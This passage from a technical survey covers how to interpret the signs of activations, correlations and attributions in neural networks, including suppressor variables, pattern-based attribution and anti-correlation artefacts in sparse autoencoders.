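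The signs of activations in the circuits were unreliable too. In one circuit, a unit was negative on female names, but in the full model it was positive on male names. Another unit seemed to lower the logit of "him" when the first person in the sentence was female. In the full model, its activation at the point of prediction didn't depend on that person, so it could not have had this effect. Drori attributes these problems to the search rather than to sparse training, and notes that setting the removed parts to zero, instead of to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the circuits less faithful. Either way, one should check the sign of a unit's activation in the full model before using it to interpret a circuit.

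Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across ordinary text rather than on a chosen task. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when the weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. Rules held up for only 15% of the non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in the small language model Pythia-70m. The rules describe when a weight matters, not whether it excites or inhibits.

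Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally capable model, so it is unlikely to replace the analysis of ordinary models.

### Negative pre-activations

Negative numbers can also matter without inhibiting anything. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use the negative side of GELU and SiLU units, which many researchers treat as inactive. They selected the units in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, usually the top 1%. On ordinary text, they set only the negative pre-activations of these units to zero.

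Making this small change to 2% of the units doubled the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and making it to 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. Changing the same number of random units had a much smaller effect. Matching the damage from changing 1% of the selected units required changing between 20% and 50% of the units whose pre-activations were closest to normal.

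Changing the selected units harmed grammar most. Kong and colleagues used two sets of sentence pairs, each pair containing one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the selected units, but not when they changed enough other units to raise perplexity by the same amount. In Llama, the extra errors were concentrated on punctuation and on words such as determiners and auxiliaries. Changes to early layers had the largest effect.

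The negative side of GELU seems to separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues looked at the ten pairs of words that one unit in Pythia 1.4B separated most, relative to how similar they were as inputs. In eight of these pairs, both pre-activations were negative but unequal. GELU keeps part of that difference, turning −0.5 into −0.15 and −3 into −0.004, while ReLU would turn both into 0.

These results make sense only because the sign of the pre-activation is fixed. Kong and colleagues changed GELU units in Pythia and SiLU gates in the other three models, and the sign is fixed in both cases because neither function is odd. The same change to the up vectors' outputs would have had no fixed meaning, because their signs can flip. Replacing negative values with zero in one version of the model would be equivalent to replacing positive values with zero in the version with flipped signs.

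Even with a fixed sign, a negative pre-activation isn't necessarily inhibitory, because its effect on a logit depends on the unit's outgoing weights and, in gated models, also on the sign of the up vector's output. The experiment shows that the model depends on the negative values of these units, but it doesn't show which later units or logits those values raise or lower.

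## Telling a negative correlation from a negative effect

If either of two units is sign-free, the sign of the correlation between their activations is arbitrary, because

corr(−h₁, h₂) = −corr(h₁, h₂)

If two tanh units have a correlation of −0.8, flipping the sign of one changes it to +0.8. So "these neurons are anti-correlated" is meaningful only once both have a chosen sign. The same is true of sigmoid units, since replacing h by 1 − h also reverses a correlation, and of the hidden units of SwiGLU layers. ReLU units and transcoder features have fixed signs, so the signs of their correlations are also fixed.

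One can also correlate the units' contributions to an output. If the outgoing weights in the example are 2 and −1, the contributions 2h₁ and −h₂ have a correlation of +0.8, so the two units tend to push the output the same way. This sign is meaningful because flipping a unit reverses both its activation and its outgoing weight, which leaves its contribution unchanged. With three units, the product of the three pairwise correlations between activations also keeps its sign under flips, because each unit appears in two of them. If all three correlations are −0.4, flips can make two of them positive but never all three.

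### Comparing units across networks

Two networks trained from different random starts may contain the same tanh unit with opposite signs. Signed correlation would then give a perfect match a score of −1. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) avoids this by pairing the features of different multimodal models one-to-one so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. Absolute values are never negative, so even unrelated features get a positive average. To estimate how high the average would be by chance, the study repeats the whole matching after shifting one model's activations in time.

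Ignoring the sign of a correlation is a mistake when the units' signs are fixed. Two ReLU units with a correlation of −0.8 respond to different inputs, but a score that uses the absolute value would treat them as a good match. A signed measure, such as the one in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), suits such units better. For two networks of equal size, this measure is the average correlation between units under the best one-to-one matching.

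Other measures compare whole layers. Linear CKA is unchanged by any orthogonal transformation, meaning any combination of rotations and reflections, and flipping a unit's sign is a reflection. SVCCA and PWCCA are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, including sign flips, as *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) notes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that this wider invariance is too broad. One reason, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) repeats, is that it makes all full-rank representations equivalent when a layer has more units than there are data points.

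Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar a network's responses to each pair of inputs are, then compares the resulting tables between networks. According to *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), orthogonal transformations don't affect RSA if they don't affect the measure it applies to pairs of inputs. These transformations, such as flipping the sign of one unit, leave Euclidean distance unchanged but can change correlation across units, because correlation first subtracts each response's average over the units, and flipping a unit changes that average.

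Psychologists met this problem with questionnaires, where the direction of an item is often arbitrary. Revelle, in *congruence {psych}*, reproduces an example from a 1969 paper by Jacob Cohen, in which two people rate five items on a scale with a midpoint of 3.5. Their ratings are (2, 6, 5, 6, 4) and (1, 3, 5, 4, 4), and the correlation between them is 0.67. Reversing the first item changes the 2 to a 5 and the 1 to a 6, and the correlation becomes −0.37. Correlation subtracts each person's average from their ratings. Subtracting the midpoint instead and taking the cosine gives 0.49 with or without the reversal.

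| Comparison | Does flipping one tanh unit change it? |
|---|---|
| Matching units by signed correlation | Yes |
| Matching units by absolute correlation | No |
| Linear CKA | No |
| SVCCA, PWCCA | No |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | No |
| RSA with correlations across units | Yes, in general |

A measure that ignores flips can still vary between networks that compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues write a layer's table of similarities between inputs as a sum of terms v·vᵀ, one for each unit, where v lists the unit's activations. A flip leaves the term unchanged, since (−v)(−v)ᵀ = v·vᵀ, but doubling a ReLU unit's activation multiplies its term by four. Extra units whose effects on the output cancel add further terms. If there are few enough inputs relative to their dimension, the table of a wide enough ReLU network can be made to have a correlation close to 1 or close to −1 with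 almost any reference table, without changing the network's function. A negative correlation between two networks' tables is therefore not evidence that they compute different things.

### A negative weight without a correlation

Fixed signs do not make a correlation a guide to an effect. The suppressor variable is the standard example. Suppose a model has to estimate a signal s from two inputs,

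x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

where d is noise unrelated to s. The best estimate is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. The weight on x₂ is −1, although x₂ is independent of s.

A reader could easily mistake a negative attribution to x₂ for evidence against s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would subtract the age-related part of blood pressure, so age would get a negative weight, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the disease is less common in older people.

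Even the sign of the weight depends on how the noise enters the inputs. If x₂ were −d, the best estimate of s would be x₁ + x₂, which gives x₂ a weight of +1 although it would still be unrelated to s.

The reverse can also happen, with a positive weight and a negative correlation. Let

y = x₁ + 0.5·x₂

where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The covariance of x₂ with y is

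0.5·1 + 1·(−0.9) = −0.4

Since the variance of y is 0.35, the correlation between x₂ and y is about −0.68. Raising x₂ alone raises y, but in the data a high x₂ usually comes with a low x₁, which lowers y by more than the high x₂ raises it. A correlation combines an input's own effect with the effects of everything that varies with it.

### Weights and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and six co-authors separated two things that people had been reading from the same linear model. The weights W show how to extract a signal from the data, as in ŝ = Wᵀx. The patterns A show how the extracted signal appears in the data, as in x = A·ŝ + ε, where ε is whatever remains. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the conversion as

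A = Σₓ · W · Σₛ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σₛ that of the extracted signals. To derive it, take the covariance of both sides of x = A·ŝ + ε with ŝ. The left side is Σₓ·W. The right side is A·Σₛ, provided that ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. The formula also assumes a linear relationship and an invertible Σₛ, which means that no extracted signal is a combination of the others.

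In the suppressor example, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. If s and d are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then Σₓ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The pattern is Σₓ·W divided by the variance of the output. With W = (1, −1), Σₓ·W = (1, 0) and the variance of ŝ is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and x₂ has a pattern value of 0 despite its weight of −1. The sign can also reverse. Suppose y = x₁ + 0.5·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The weights are (1, 0.5), but the pattern is about (1.57, −1.14), because x₂ correlates negatively with y even though its effect on y is positive.

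A pattern describes the model's output, which may differ from the true signal. A poorly trained model that subtracts only half of x₂ has weights (1, −0.5) and pattern (1.2, 0.4). The pattern's value for x₂ is positive because some of the noise d remains in the output. A model that subtracts too much would have a negative value there, but neither sign would mean that x₂ is related to s.

Patterns also do not determine the orientation of a sign-free unit. If W extracts several hidden components and one of them flips, its weights and its pattern both change sign, so the product of its weight and pattern value for any given input stays the same.

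### Which attribution methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do with a suppressor. Their target is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

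w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

The suppressor's weight can therefore be larger than that of the informative input. At one setting that the paper plots (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the formulas give these scores:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations between inputs | 0.70·x₁ | −0.71·x₂ |
| Rise in squared error after deleting the input | 1.02 | 0.25 |
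| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | Positive | 0 |
| FIRM | Positive | 0 |

SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which one could add the inputs. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies between data points with different values of an input. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one data point, also credits the suppressor, as do integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs. For a linear model, the method gives the weight times the distance from the baseline, which is also non-zero.)

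The methods that give x₂ a score of zero all use the correlations in the data, but using them doesn't guarantee a score of zero. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, which even depends on the value of x₁. Deletion and shuffling are forms of ablation, so an ablation can correctly show that a model relies on an input that carries no information about the target.

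Wilming, Budding and colleagues measured the problem with artificial images in the benchmark *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023, first released in 2021). They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal occupied the two left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class occupied the two upper corners. They trained linear classifiers and scored each attribution method by how well it separated the signal's pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

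When the signal was strong enough for near-perfect classification, Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks scored close to 1. LIME and two methods based on shuffling levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through a network, scored in between. Some methods gave more credit to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

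These scores measure agreement with a definition of importance under which a pixel is important only if it is associated with the class. Pattern estimates almost exactly that association, so the definition partly explains its success. The benchmark also used absolute values, so it shows which pixels a method highlights but not whether the method gives them the right sign.

### What the weight does report

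One could reply that a weight of −1 on x₂ is correct because the model does subtract x₂. An attribution method that gave x₂ a score of zero would hide part of the computation. In 2020, Janzing and co-authors made a related argument that SHAP should ignore correlations between inputs.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model uses. Their objection is that people draw conclusions about the data from the results. They call for the statistical association property, under which a method may give an input non-zero importance only if that input is associated with the target. The two sides are answering different questions, and for the suppressor x₂ the answers differ:

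| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the output change if x₂ alone rises by 1? | It falls by 1 |
| How does it change if d rises by 1, which raises both inputs? | It stays the same |
| On average, how does s differ when x₂ is higher by 1? | It doesn't |
| How does s differ when x₂ is higher by 1 and x₁ is the same? | It is lower by 1 |

The weight answers the question in the first row, and the pattern answers the one in the third. The last row shows that x₂ is evidence against s only when x₁ is known. The weight is the right quantity for claiming that one unit in a network inhibits another, where a pattern could have the wrong sign, but not for claiming that a negative input makes a disease less likely.

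Some practical questions require knowing both the effect and the correlation. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may be using the attribute to predict performance or removing the attribute's influence from other inputs. Checking whether the model's final output still varies with the attribute across real applicants would help distinguish these cases.

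### Extending patterns to non-linear models

Gjølbye and colleagues extended patterns to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model near one data point, as LIME does. It then takes training examples, gives more weight to those near that point, and calculates how each input varies with the linear model's output ỹ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

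Their worked example has inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁·s₂. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its slopes are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so the suppressor x₃ gets credit whenever s₁ and s₂ differ. With ordinary covariances, Cov(x₃, ỹ) is proportional to

s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂) = 0

and the credit disappears.

The paper applies this calculation to any local neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but focusing on nearby examples changes the covariances. In the earlier case, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s and d are normally distributed with variance 1. Weighting the examples by a bell curve of standard deviation 1 around the chosen point changes the covariance matrix from [[2, 1], [1, 1]] to [[0.6, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4]], and the pattern from (1, 0) to about (0.67, −0.33). As the curve narrows further, the pattern approaches the original weights,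 up to scale. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the noise varies.

On 64 by 64 images of simple shapes, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the two non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which use no model. It also appeared to match the locations of artificial lesions in brain scans better than LIME did. The researchers tuned every method's settings against images with known answers, which most applications don't have. They again scored only absolute values.

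### Salience in ordinary images

Suppressors may not be the main reason that attribution maps mislead. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the images in each class had it, so it carried no information about the class but might act as a suppressor. In the third, no training image had it. They applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark.

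The networks in the first condition used the watermark. Their score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. Attribution maps hardly reflected this reliance. Under all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

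The networks trained with an uninformative watermark gave it less importance than those that had never seen one, the opposite of what we would expect if suppression were the main cause. Clark and colleagues attribute the results mainly to salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges. Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values, left the images looking the same but lowered the watermark's importance under gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, and under integrated gradients in two of the three conditions. In a second experiment, with animals and vehicles, most methods likewise gave more importance to lightness in brighter images.

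This resembles the earlier problem with baselines, since reversing the code moves zero from black to white. Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that the attributions are largely independent of the model. That is less certain, because watermarks can affect networks trained without them. Such networks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so some of the importance may reflect a real effect on the output. The study also used absolute values, so it did not test signs.

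### Anti-correlation without inhibition

Two features can be negatively correlated simply because they never occur together. If one is active on a share p of inputs and the other on a share q, and each is either 0 or 1, their covariance is −pq and their correlation is

−√( pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

If two features are never active together, the strength of their negative correlation depends on how common they are. The correlation is only about −0.01 if each is active 1% of the time, but −1 if each is active half the time.

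To test whether a French feature inhibits a Python feature, one can remove the French feature on French text and see whether the Python feature turns on. If it does, the French feature was suppressing it. If it stays off, one can activate the French feature on Python code instead. If the Python feature's activation then falls, the negative effect is real, but it may have no influence on ordinary inputs, like the interference weights between features that are never active together.

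Softmax produces negative correlations because its outputs, such as attention shares or the probabilities of output tokens, add up to one. Each output's covariances with the others must add up to minus its own variance, so if an output varies at all, at least one of these covariances is negative. With only two outputs, the correlation is exactly −1.

To test for a negative effect, one can change the suspected inhibitor and measure the scores before the softmax. If a component raises the logit of "cat" and the probability of "dog" falls, comparing the logit of "dog" with a third word's shows whether the component suppresses "dog", as in the earlier tests of suppression. For attention, one can compare the scores of two other tokens for the same attending token.

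Training for sparsity can also create anti-correlation in the tool a researcher uses to study a model. Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. With k = 1, two features that respond to nearly the same thing take turns:

| Input | Feature 1 before selection | Feature 2 before selection | Feature 1 after | Feature 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
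| A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Selection changes the correlation from above 0.99 to about −0.92. A penalty on the total activation can have a similar effect, because using one feature makes an overlapping one unnecessary.

If both features describe the same vector at the same point in the model, neither can act on the other there, so the correlation cannot reflect inhibition between them. Recomputing the activations without the autoencoder's selection step shows how much of the correlation comes from that step. A penalty changes the trained weights, so checking its influence would require retraining with a weaker one. For features in different layers, one can add the earlier feature's direction to the original model's residual stream and measure the later feature before any selection. Only a fall in the later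 feature's value is evidence of a negative effect.

Two inputs to a unit can also move in opposite directions because both depend on a third variable. For example, the two position signals to the newline feature both depend on the token's position. Changing one signal directly while holding the position fixed leaves the other unchanged, unless there is a path between them.
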